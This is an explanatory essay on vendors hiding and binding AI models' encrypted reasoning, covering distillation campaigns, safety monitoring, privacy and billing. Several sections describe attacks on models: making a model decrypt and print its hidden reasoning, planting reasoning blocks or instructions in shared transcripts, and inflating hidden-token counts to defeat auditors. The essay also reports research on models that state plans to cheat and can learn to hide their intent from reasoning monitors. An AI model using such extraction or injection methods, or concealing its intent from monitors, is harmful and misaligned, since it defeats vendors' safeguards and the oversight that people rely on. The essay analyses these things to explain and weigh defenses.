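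A campaign against OpenAI in July fits the argument better. OpenAI first noticed it on 1 July. It counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July. These users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and had the model write it out in readable form. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that nobody broke the company's encryption. The campaign exploited the weakness that Matthew Green had found in May.

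The 16,000 prompts were attempts, and OpenAI hasn't said how many succeeded. It attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. It gave no technical evidence for this and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

### What hidden reasoning adds to training

Both vendors have tested the value of full reasoning by training models on it. The Chinese journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student model trained on the full reasoning of its teacher, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 80.4% on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Measuring how much the student learned from the summaries would also require its score before training.

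OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a more detailed experiment. The teacher, a model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. Two copies of the same student model then learned from its work, one from the summaries that customers can see and the other from the full reasoning. Both then received a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The table gives their scores on two cybersecurity tests, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

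| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores come from the setting with the largest limit, about 520,000 tokens. With about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed after reinforcement learning, with the student trained on summaries scoring 18.0% and the other 13.6%. This may be because a student trained on long reasoning also reasons at length and runs out of tokens. OpenAI plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

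Independent researchers have found a similar advantage. In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) used open-weight models, so they could compare the hidden reasoning with the reasoning they got a model to reveal. On average across several mathematics and programming tests, a student model trained on the revealed reasoning did 2.09 times as well as one trained on answers alone, 1.25 times as well as one trained on summaries, and 96.7% as well as one trained on the true hidden reasoning.

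Javaheri and colleagues offer the most serious objection. They point out that researchers usually test a student straight after distillation, although a real distiller would probably continue with reinforcement learning. In their experiment, a small model expanded summaries of the teacher's reasoning into approximate versions of the original, and a student learned from these. At first, this student did worse on hard mathematics problems than one trained on the full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the gap essentially disappeared, and both did better than a student trained without distillation.

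The team got similar results with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. To compare these with the full reasoning, they used a version of the extraction attack by Panfilov and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on this study. The team told the vendors, who approved publication.

OpenAI can reply that in its own experiment a gap of eight to ten points remained after reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, and their students had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a serious competitor's model would have. But OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning and apparently trained its student on the summaries without first expanding them. A well-funded distiller could expand them and train for longer. Full reasoning is probably still better training material, especially for long security tasks, but a distiller who can buy summaries can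 get much of the benefit without it.

### Whether distillers have to edit the context

Anthropic calls changing the earlier part of a conversation "a common and publicly documented technique" in large distillation campaigns. It explains that a user could edit the text before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt its own reasoning and print it. The attack by Panfilov and colleagues makes this credible, but Anthropic gives no figure for how common the technique is.

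The July campaign against OpenAI used a different conversation instead of an edited one. This makes little difference to a prefix check, because the text before the reasoning changes in both cases. A rule against stolen reasoning also affects a shop that fixes a typing error, because the server has only the transcript to go by and a distiller may need to add only one sentence.

Distillers can also obtain a model's reasoning without editing its context. Lu and colleagues got models to write their reasoning into the visible answer just by how they worded the request. They did this only with open-weight models, so the same wording might fail on Claude or GPT. Still, a prefix check doesn't prevent such a request from working, because it protects earlier reasoning and the model is producing this reasoning for the first time. Vendors need other defenses against these requests, and both Anthropic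 and OpenAI have them.

### Abilities without safeguards

Vendors distill their own models to make cheaper versions, so distillation isn't dangerous in itself. They argue that it becomes a safety problem when a competitor does it, because the student model learns abilities from the transcripts but not the protections around them. When Claude refuses to help with a weapon, the refusal comes partly from its training and partly from separate filters on Anthropic's servers. A student model trained on thousands of successful coding tasks gets few examples of refusals, and it can't copy the filters at all.

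Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says distillers have released models without comparable safeguards. Its example is the Chinese developer Zhipu, which it says distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models. OpenAI's experiment supports part of this. The teacher model did only permitted work, yet the student trained on its full reasoning did better on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers.

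In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes. DeepSeek accounted for fewer than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, yet its models are among the strongest in China. Sokhansanj wants a US government institute to study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities and whether open-weight models already offer the same help.

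The DeepSeek comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and 150,000 may be plenty for distillation. Lu and colleagues took their training questions from a collection of about 114,000. But OpenAI's experiment doesn't resolve Sokhansanj's general doubt, because it compared two kinds of distillation and included no student model trained without it. The results show that withholding full reasoning could lower a distilled model's score on a security test by up to about ten points, but not how dangerous the model would have been without distillation.

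Leaving out safeguards is also the distiller's choice. A company that reached the same level through its own research could release its model just as carelessly. The prefix check can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but it can't determine what protections a competitor adds. Delay has some value in cybersecurity, where it gives defenders time to fix flaws before more attackers can find them.

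### Anthropic's results in October

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new defenses had reduced the data distillers harvest from Claude by about 90 to 99%, though it called the evidence early. The measure was "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

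To count those tokens, Anthropic has to recognize both the distillers and the reasoning they obtain. Extraction it fails to notice presumably isn't counted, so a distiller who found a method that was harder to detect, or switched to rebuilding reasoning from summaries, would look like one who had given up. 日本時事新聞 adds that the figure refers to Anthropic's own platform. In February, Anthropic said resellers spread their traffic over its API and outside cloud services, so part of the fall could be traffic that moved to those services. Even so, a fall this large is hard to explain by miscounting alone.

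许 describes three groups of defenses behind the result:

- Limits on reusing old reasoning, including the prefix check and the restrictions by model and account.
- Classifiers, which are models that judge whether a request is an attempt at extraction. They work in two stages and wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.
- Penalties for persistence. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

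Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but lawful customers also pay when a classifier wrongly blocks their requests, a drawback Anthropic acknowledges. At that rate, a shop that sends 10,000 ordinary requests a day would have fewer than ten wrongly blocked each day.

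The headline figure covers all of these defenses together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the prefix check. In October, older accounts were still exempt from the check by default. The classifiers also ran on Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which have no prefix check, so any fall on those two models must have another cause. But distillers constantly lose accounts and have to open new ones, and Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first.

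Suppose distillers used to extract 1,000 tokens. The classifiers and bans stop 90% of that, and the prefix check stops 90% of the rest. That leaves 10 tokens, a 99% reduction. The check would have stopped 900 tokens if Anthropic had introduced it first, but after the other defenses it stops only 90. The second number is the one that matters to customers, because if Anthropic dropped only the check, distillers would extract 90 more tokens and the total reduction would be 90% instead of 99%.

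Anthropic has data that would help find the real number. It also records changed prefixes on the exempt accounts, so it could compare old and new accounts using the same model. The comparison would be imperfect because distillers who know the rule have a reason to prefer old accounts.

### OpenAI's rule and its tests

OpenAI's current defenses work at two levels. At the level of single requests, OpenAI trains its models to recognize attempts to draw out their reasoning, using attacks that succeeded in the past. One set of classifiers examines what customers send, and another checks for leaked reasoning in what the model returns, including the values it passes to a customer's tools. At the second level, OpenAI looks for groups of accounts that act together. OpenAI says it now takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and it shares what it learns about methods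 with other AI companies.

The first level also includes a restriction on edits much like Anthropic's. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a developer changes an earlier message, the API "automatically drops the subsequent reasoning" (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). Replacing old turns with a summary or shortening an old tool result has the same effect. As at Anthropic, the developer can still change the text. OpenAI's own compaction service preserves later reasoning.

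After an edit, Anthropic returns an error by default, while OpenAI drops the reasoning and still answers. The shop's program would keep working with OpenAI, but the shop might not notice that the agent had to think everything through again. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's documentation warns of higher costs, longer waits and sometimes worse answers.

To test these defenses, OpenAI had six AI models attack its systems, adapting their approach to the responses. The models had only the information an outside customer would have. The table shows their average success rate.

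| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defenses | GPT-6.2 Astra, new defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the columns differ in both the model and the defenses. The second row still helps in judging the edit rule, because a rule about old reasoning does little to protect the answer to a current question. Most of the roughly 25-fold drop in that row must therefore come from training and classifiers. If they worked equally well on reasoning about earlier questions, they would have reduced the 54.0% success rate to about 2%. The edit rule and the barrier between models would then account for the remaining drop from 2% to 0.2%, which is roughly tenfold.

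This is only a rough estimate, because the same classifier may perform differently against the two kinds of attack. It suggests that binding reasoning to its conversation adds real protection, and that the other defenses would stop most attacks without it. The estimate doesn't show how much the other defenses burden lawful customers because, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's report gives no false-positive rate.

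### Milder alternatives

A classifier with a false-positive rate below 0.1% burdens people who edit transcripts much less than a prefix check does. If the shop's program shortens old order records before every request, the classifier might wrongly stop one request in a thousand, while the prefix check would affect nearly every long conversation until the shop rewrote the program. The prefix check would not affect a shop that only adds messages, so the classifier would inconvenience that shop more.

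Anthropic has a good argument that classifiers alone are not enough. A classifier has to estimate what a request is for, so distillers can keep rewording the request until the classifier misclassifies it. Rewording doesn't help against the prefix check, which only compares two texts. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was distilling Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Distillers who adapt that quickly will also find the weak points in a classifier.

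Sokhansanj proposes concentrating on fraudulent access, meaning false identities, networks of accounts and the resellers behind them. This would leave honest developers alone, and OpenAI has already taken a step in this direction by requiring approval for any service that gives outsiders direct access to its models. But banning accounts has so far been a slow way to stop distillers, who replace each banned account with a new one. Javaheri and colleagues recommend defenses that examine many related requests together, but acknowledge that these are hard to run in real time when the requests come from different accounts and places.

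The most promising compromise may be to let trusted customers keep editing. Anthropic in effect tried this by exempting older accounts, but it ended the exemption with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An account's age is a poor sign that the customer can be trusted, because distillers can buy old accounts, and CyberScoop reports that Chinese companies already get thousands of accounts on black or gray markets. Verifying a customer's identity would be stricter, but in February Anthropic listed programs for universities, security researchers and startups among the routes that fraudsters exploited most.

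Some burden on lawful customers is unavoidable. As the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April, companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. The claim that no milder restriction would work as well remains the weakest of the five, because the vendors' headline results report the combined effect of all their defenses. To support it, Anthropic would have to show how much more reasoning distillers obtain from carefully verified customers who are allowed to edit the context than from customers who are not.

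### The commercial interest

Anthropic and OpenAI would want to block distillers even if distillation posed no danger to the public. In February, Anthropic complained that competitors could acquire its abilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them. It also cited distillation as a reason for the United States to keep restricting advanced chip exports to China, a policy that holds back some of Anthropic's competitors.

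OpenAI's revised usage policies, which took effect on 20 November, make the commercial interest plainer. As 日本時事新聞 describes them, customers may not use OpenAI's models to produce training data, grade answers or select data for a model that would replace OpenAI's. The safety argument can't justify this rule, because it would apply even to a competitor that copied all of OpenAI's safeguards.

AI companies' own practices also weaken their complaint about distillation. Elon Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Sokhansanj argues that frontier models themselves learned from public knowledge and open research, and that a new legal right over their outputs would concentrate power in a few companies.

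Anthropic can point out that its defenses cost it money. 许 reports that the company turned away significant revenue by refusing distillers' requests, which ran to trillions of tokens. A vendor that cared only about this quarter's sales would have kept those customers. But one would also expect a company protecting its lead to make this sacrifice, since a cheap competitor with similar abilities could take far more revenue later.

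Sokhansanj's legal case against calling distillation theft quickly became dated. He wrote in July that distillers received the same kind of output as any customer. He said the position would be different if they could obtain full hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they could. In September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign that had tried to obtain such reasoning in July. Vendors have a stronger claim to keep that reasoning secret than to control what customers do with ordinary answers.

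Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July that technology could also help solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Technical measures don't require new rights over model outputs, but the vendor alone decides how to design them, and some designs benefit it in other ways. For example, developers who want to keep recent reasoning when they shorten a conversation now depend on the vendors' own compaction. The distillation threat is still real, but that dependence gives both companies less reason to look for a version of the rule that would let trusted customers keep editing.

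## Other reasons given: monitoring, tampering, privacy and cost

Some arguments for hiding or locking a model's reasoning would apply even if nobody trained a competing model on it. OpenAI has argued that hidden reasoning helps it watch for misbehavior. Anthropic cites its customers' privacy and, as a side benefit, lower costs. Security researchers have described a danger from planted reasoning, which gives vendors another reason to control what customers send back.

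These arguments support different restrictions, so a good reason to hide r2 from the shop may not be a reason to discard it when the shop corrects a1.

### Monitoring

OpenAI made its argument in September 2024, when it released o1 without showing customers the reasoning:

1. A model's reasoning can reveal an intention that its answer conceals, such as a plan to manipulate the user.
2. It is good evidence of intentions only if OpenAI doesn't train it to please readers. Otherwise the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning and misbehave anyway.
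3. Reasoning without that training can contain things OpenAI doesn't want customers to see.
4. OpenAI should therefore leave the reasoning untrained and keep it hidden.

OpenAI acknowledged that competitive advantage also influenced the decision.

OpenAI's later research supports the first two steps. In 2025, it reported that its reasoning models often openly stated plans to cheat, in words such as "Let's hack", and that a second model reading the reasoning could catch them. It also warned that models can learn to hide their intent if training directly penalizes what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone. The company now treats this monitoring as one layer of protection alongside safety training, behavioral tests and code review by AI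 agents. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes this lack of control as good, presumably because a model with more control could keep a plan out of its reasoning.

These arguments support leaving the reasoning alone in training, but a vendor can do that without hiding it. Showing r2 to the shop doesn't train the model. Customers might complain about rude or alarming reasoning, and the vendor might then train the model not to produce it. Despite that risk, OpenAI lets anyone read the reasoning of its open-weight models, and Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

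The third step has better support in some subjects than in others. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the summary of a study by Panfilov and colleagues, who found hazardous information in a model's reasoning even where its answer safely refused the request. A vendor has good reason to withhold such passages, but they hardly justify hiding the reasoning behind a routine decision, such as whether to refund a kettle.

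Hiding the reasoning from customers hasn't kept it out of training either. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses how OpenAI mistakenly gave grading models access to the reasoning during reinforcement learning for some recent models, so the scores might have rewarded reasoning that looked good. Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitoring, and the reviewer at Redwood, an AI safety group, mostly agreed with its analysis. The pressure to produce good-looking reasoning still came from inside the companies, so a vendor that wants honest reasoning first has to keep it away from its own graders.

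The monitoring argument does even less to justify limits on editing. OpenAI can check r2 as the model writes it, before the shop can change anything, and correcting a1 a week later doesn't undo that check. A forged r2 could mislead a monitor that rereads the whole history, though, which is a modest reason to prevent alteration.

Attackers have used changed contexts to make models print their reasoning, so OpenAI could argue that the edit rule protects the secrecy of that reasoning. But monitoring doesn't require keeping the reasoning from every attacker. OpenAI might feel pressure to polish the reasoning if millions of customers saw it every day, but not if a few attackers did. Preventing distillation requires stricter secrecy, because a few determined attackers can do most of the damage.

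### Tampering

Planted reasoning could be more dangerous than the same text planted elsewhere. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its models, Claude should treat instructions in tool results, documents and search results as information, not as commands. It should also be wary when a user's message contains text that supposedly comes from the developer or Anthropic, unless the text asks for more caution. So Claude should be suspicious of a delivery note that orders the agent to approve all refunds.

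In r2, the same idea could appear as something the agent had already established, for example that staff had approved this refund an hour ago, rather than as an order.

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to trust its own reasoning unconditionally either. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to consider that imperfect training or malicious people may have distorted its values and corrupted its reasoning. They warn that a series of plausible steps can lead to a harmful conclusion, and say Claude should suspect manipulation if it finds itself reasoning toward helping someone gain outsized power. These warnings mostly concern bad values and bad arguments, so they wouldn't cover a false statement about a refund.

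Askell and Carlsmith also concede that deception can be hard to detect from within a single conversation. The UK AI Security Institute's tests support this, since Claude Opus 4.5 often failed to flag inserted text. A vendor therefore has good reason to verify the model's reasoning with a check outside the model.

Encryption already stops attackers from inventing reasoning. But an attacker could open an ordinary account, get the model to reason about a standing approval for all refunds, and copy that reasoning block into someone else's transcript. Before vendors tied blocks to their origin, the server would accept it because the model had written it.

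The attacker would need a way into that transcript. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Matthew Green warned developers who offer a chat window to filter what customers type. If the shop's program passes on structured data from a message unchecked, a customer could insert a reasoning block. The summary that Schneier reprints describes another route, in which attackers publish agent transcripts with instructions hidden in the encrypted blocks. A developer who continues such a transcript sends the hidden instructions to the model.

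Anthropic's prefix check should stop the chat-window attack, because the block comes from a different conversation. It is less reliable against shared transcripts, because every block still matches its prefix if the attacker publishes the whole conversation unchanged. However, the attacker then has to leave in the text that prompted the planted reasoning, and a careful reader might find it. Account binding protects better against this, because the blocks come from a stranger's account.

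The prefix check also helps developers clean up after planted text misleads the model. Anthropic tells developers to put a file in a tool result, where the model should be suspicious of it, if the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust it. Suppose a planted delivery note misleads the model anyway, and the shop later deletes the note. Any reasoning that accepted the note is still in the transcript, and a hurried developer may not think to remove it. Under the prefix check, deleting the note automatically invalidates that reasoning. This is probably the best argument for the rule apart from distillation, though the rule is imprecise for this purpose.

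Hiding the reasoning makes tampering harder for the customer to notice. The blogger patrick (2026) looked for the model's reasoning in Claude Code's session logs and found a 600-character signature but no text (*The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*). A planted block would look much the same. The vendor can decrypt it and scan it for obvious attacks, but only the shop knows whether its staff approved a particular refund. If the shop could read r2, it would notice a false approval.

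A vendor can prevent tampering without hiding anything, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The risk of tampering is therefore an argument for integrity and binding, and against secrecy.

### Privacy

Anthropic gives two reasons for tying the thinking blocks of its newest models to an account. The first is that the blocks can contain private information that someone inspecting the transcript can't see. The second is that distillers can't move harvested transcripts to a new account after a ban.

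Suppose a programmer attaches a session log to a public bug report. She deletes a password from the readable text, but the model had repeated it in its reasoning, which the log stores as an encrypted block. A stranger who got the vendor's server to decrypt the block and print the contents would have the password. Panfilov and colleagues recovered personal data and credentials from public logs this way.

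The prefix check does little to stop this, because the log also contains the prefix. The stranger could send back the whole conversation unchanged and add a question at the end. Anthropic has defenses against requests to print the reasoning, but the programmer's privacy would depend on those defenses working every time. With account binding, the server drops the block before it reaches the model.

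This protection doesn't cover the readable text, which may be just as sensitive. It also doesn't stop a colleague with a linked account from using a leaked block, and it doesn't apply to reasoning from Opus 5.5.

Green pointed out another weakness that matters to customers with zero data retention. If a vendor encrypts everyone's reasoning with one key and rarely changes it, anyone who stole the key could read every block collected from any customer. A rule that only compares account identifiers after decryption wouldn't prevent this. A separate key for each account would limit the damage to one account.

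A simpler way to prevent leaks is not to send the reasoning out. Someone who asks a single question and never continues the conversation doesn't need the thinking block, so the vendor could omit it. For longer conversations, the vendor could keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the developer an identifier. A leaked log would then contain no reasoning to decrypt, although the vendor would still have to prevent strangers from using the identifier.

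The drawback is that the vendor has to store the reasoning. Account binding is better for a customer that forbids this, such as the hospital with zero data retention. Account binding also addresses a risk created by the vendors' own design. Panfilov and colleagues observe that most vendors chose a simple system in which blocks could be used widely over one that would decrypt them only in the original conversation.

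Privacy only partly supports hiding the model's thinking. Encryption keeps a casual reader of the leaked log from seeing the password, but it also keeps the programmer from finding and deleting it. She can remove all the thinking blocks before posting the log, which does no harm because nobody needs to continue the conversation from that copy. But she has to know that the blocks may contain something private.

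### Cost

In the same help-centre article, Anthropic says an additional benefit of keeping the context unchanged is that the API can reuse cached prompts more often. This saves money, but developers who edit the context already pay the extra cost of doing so.

Suppose the shop corrects a1 and 20,000 tokens follow the correction. Writing those tokens to the cache again costs ten cents on Opus 5.5, and the shop can decide whether having the right return period is worth that. Anthropic can recover its costs by charging for the extra processing, without forbidding the combination of old reasoning and new text.

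The argument is stronger when computing power is scarce, because one customer's avoidable processing can then slow down everyone else's requests. On the API, higher prices for uncached input already discourage such processing. A flat monthly plan doesn't discourage it, because the vendor bears the cost, but in the vendor's own app, the vendor's software manages the transcript anyway.

The prefix check also doesn't match how the cache works. An edit made the next morning still invalidates the later reasoning, even though the standard cache has expired and there is nothing left to reuse. The shop may remove r1 from the start of a conversation without failing the check, but the servers then have to reprocess everything after it. A rule designed to save money would allow the next-morning edit and forbid the removal of r1.

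Claude Opus 5 has prompt caching and no prefix check, so the savings from caching don't depend on the rule. The rule can even raise costs when the model has to redo lost reasoning. Cost is a good reason for Anthropic to keep recommending stable prefixes and making them cheap, but not to require them.

The table adds distillation for comparison and shows how far each reason supports each restriction.

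| Reason | Hiding the reasoning | Preventing alteration | Binding to the conversation | Binding to the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Yes | Little | Yes, but a milder rule might do | Yes |
| Monitoring | Weakly | A little | No | No |
| Tampering | No, it conceals planted text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Against outsiders only | No | A little | Yes, if reasoning must leave the vendor |
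| Cost | No | No | As advice only | No |

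## What customers can no longer inspect

Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, but it also leaves customers with less information when an agent makes a mistake. They can still find out most of what the model worked from, but it is much harder to establish why it acted as it did.

### Four records of a wrong refund

Suppose the shop discovers on 20 November that its agent has refunded a kettle outside the 30-day limit. The order record gives the delivery date as 11/10/2026, which the shop's staff read as 11 October, 40 days earlier. The shop can look for the cause in four records:

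- The inputs: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the customer's messages and the order record.
- The actions: the agent's tool calls and its replies.
- The summary of the reasoning, if the shop asked for one.
- The reasoning itself, r2, which the shop has only in encrypted form.

The shop can confirm from the inputs that the agent had both the 30-day rule and the date, and from the actions that it called the refund function, how much it refunded and what it told the customer. Those facts fit at least three explanations. The agent may have read the date in the American order, as 10 November. It may have read the date correctly and made an exception for an upset customer. Or it may have followed an instruction that someone planted in the delivery notes. The shop needs to know which explanation is right to decide whether to change its date format, tighten its policy or filter the notes.

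| Question | Inputs | Actions | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent have the rule and the date? | Yes | No | In part | In part |
| Did it pay, and how much? | No | Yes | In part | In part |
| Did it misread the date? | Only that the date was ambiguous | No | Perhaps | Probably |
| Did it obey a planted note? | Only whether there was one | No | Perhaps | Probably |
| Would it make the same mistake again? | No | No | No | No |

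If r2 contains the words "delivered November 10, ten days ago", the shop can find a likely cause within a minute. A summary stating only that the order was within the return period would suggest that the agent was unlikely to have made a deliberate exception, but it wouldn't show which date the agent used.

The last question in the table needs an experiment. The shop could rerun the second turn 20 times with the original record and 20 times with the date written as "11 October 2026". If the agent pays in 15 of the runs with the original record and one of the runs with the new date, the date format is almost certainly the cause. This test doesn't require access to the agent's reasoning, and its result is better evidence than anything the agent wrote. However, the shop has to think of the right explanation before it can test it. That is manageable for a refund, but an agent that has worked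 on a program for six hours may have made hundreds of decisions, and readable reasoning would help the developer choose which ones to test.

### Promising an audit trail

Claude Code saves each session to the user's disk. In June, the blogger Patrick McCanna looked there for the model's reasoning and found only an encrypted signature. McCanna warned readers to understand this "before you promise anyone an audit trail", but thought a user could still log an agent's inputs, outputs and actions with some improvised work. The reasoning Claude Code displays on screen is a summary, so saving it wouldn't preserve the full reasoning.

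McCanna calls the displayed text "not authentic" in the title of his post. That is too harsh, because Anthropic's documentation describes the text as a summary, although he found the wording so indirect that a tired reader might miss it. His warning about audits is sound. The shop can promise its accountants a record of what the agent received and did, which is enough to trace every payment, but not a record of the reasoning behind a payment.

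As a partial substitute, the shop can have the agent log its reasons before each refund, including the rule it applied and the delivery date it relied on. The shop's program could then compare that date with the order record and stop the payment if they differ, which would have stopped the kettle refund. Because the program checks a stated fact, the log doesn't have to be a faithful copy of the agent's reasoning. The shop should ask for the reasons for the decision rather than the model's thinking, since several recent Claude models may refuse to share their thinking.

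McCanna also writes that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning. He gives no price or conditions, and doesn't name anyone who has such an agreement. In its current guide to thinking, Anthropic states that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought", and it mentions no exception for enterprise customers in the section on summaries. Both could be true, because a contract can provide access that a setting doesn't. But a business that needs the reasoning for compliance shouldn't count on getting it without a written commitment from Anthropic.

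### What the summaries leave out

In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues read hidden reasoning through a flaw that the vendors later fixed. Claude's reasoning on programming problems was about five times as long as the summary customers could see.

Summaries are meant to be shorter, so the ratio alone doesn't show that anything important was missing. The team therefore also compared the content of 18 pieces of reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol with their summaries, using problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition.

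In nine of the 18 Opus cases, the model wrote the answer before working it out, apparently because it remembered the problem. Eight of those nine summaries also gave the answer first, so a careful reader could have noticed. But one summary replaced "Let me verify by computing" with "Let me set up coordinates", which made the model's check of a remembered answer look like its derivation. Another presented a value as fact when the model had only guessed it and then abandoned it. A summary for GPT-5.6 Sol covered only the model's closing thoughts about formatting and included no mathematics.

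Panfilov and colleagues don't give an overall error rate, and competition problems that a model has memorized are an unusual test. Their examples still suggest how a summary could mislead the shop. If the agent had been unsure whether 11/10 meant October or November and then guessed, a summary that reported the guess without mentioning the uncertainty would leave out the most useful clue.

### Private data in blocks that nobody can read

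The team also examined reasoning that other people had published without being able to read it. It collected 6,708 agent sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and AI models, and recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning from them. The team reports finding 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that let programs access a service.

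Those figures include benchmark sessions, in which researchers often give an agent the details of an invented person. A blog post by Panfilov and colleagues also gives a total of 704 items, which leaves out the benchmarks but adds technical details such as file paths. The breakdown in the paper reconciles the two:

| Distinct items found in the reasoning | All sessions | Genuine user sessions | Genuine, and only in the reasoning |
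|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers and other items | 392 | 374 | 35 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

Of the 704 items, 279 are file and repository paths, many of them probably harmless. The 330 personal details and credentials from genuine sessions are a better measure of the danger. Of these, 29 appeared only in the reasoning, so the person who published the session could not have found them by reading the session.

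Some of these people may have removed the item from the readable text before sharing it. In other cases, the model may have supplied it from its memory of earlier work. A common trigger was a request to clean up a session, because the model then listed in its reasoning the values it had to remove.

The counts are approximate. AI models did the labeling and were told to treat doubtful values as real, which would make the totals too high. But the paper reports a second check on only 6,950 of the 27,165 blocks flagged by the first, so the team may have missed some.

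About 5% of the sessions contained at least one real item. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to be worse than public ones, which seems likely, since people tend to publish the sessions they consider safe. A company that stores its agents' transcripts can't fully answer a customer who asks what personal data it holds about her, because it can search the readable text for her address but not the blocks.

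### Paying for reasoning that customers can't count

The shop pays for hidden reasoning by the token, but it can't check the number of tokens either. Suppose its agent handles 10,000 cases a month on Claude Fable 5.1 and uses 5,000 reasoning tokens on each. At $50 per million tokens, the reasoning costs $2,500 a month. If the vendor's count were 10% too high, the shop would pay another $250 a month and have no way to detect the error. There is no evidence that any vendor overcharges in this way.

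Researchers have proposed several ways to audit these counts. In *CoIn* (2025), the vendor divides the hidden reasoning into blocks and commits to them with hashes, so it can't change them later. An independent auditor then samples some blocks and tests whether their meaning fits the rest of the reasoning and the answer. The method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts in its original tests. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead uses the question and the answer to estimate how long the reasoning should have been. A third method, for reasoning that customers can read, compares reported counts with expected ones over many requests and flags a vendor that seems to be overcharging.

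Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, played the part of a dishonest vendor and beat all three.

Against *CoIn*, the researchers padded the reasoning with copies of itself. The auditor accepted the copied blocks because they fit the answer as well as the originals. The average token count rose by 1,469%, which would raise a $100 charge to about $1,569. An auditor could easily catch exact copies, but when the researchers changed a few tokens in each copy, the best version of the attack still inflated the count by 985%.

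Rewriting answers in a longer style misled the predictive auditor, raising its estimate of the hidden reasoning by 30%. Reaching the higher figure of 247% required tampering with the auditor's training data. An auditor who collected that data independently would avoid this problem.

The third attack added 10,000 tokens to every tenth request and reported 41 too few on each of the others. The small errors canceled out the large ones in the auditor's statistics, while the total bill rose by 51%. Hoque and colleagues take this as evidence that readable reasoning isn't enough to ensure accurate billing. That is true of the statistical test, but a customer could also compare the bill with the length of the text. Their figures imply that the genuine reasoning averaged about 1,900 tokens, which in English is usually fewer than 10,000 characters. A token normally covers at least one character, so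 the text would be too short to account for a bill of 11,900 tokens. The shop still couldn't verify the exact count, but having the text would limit how far a vendor could inflate it.

Hoque and colleagues conclude that auditing hidden reasoning requires evidence the vendor doesn't control. A third party could run the model again, or the vendor could provide a cryptographic proof that the model produced the tokens. Secure hardware that only counts tokens wouldn't be enough, because a vendor could feed it padding. They discuss these solutions but haven't built them, and the overhead at scale is unknown.

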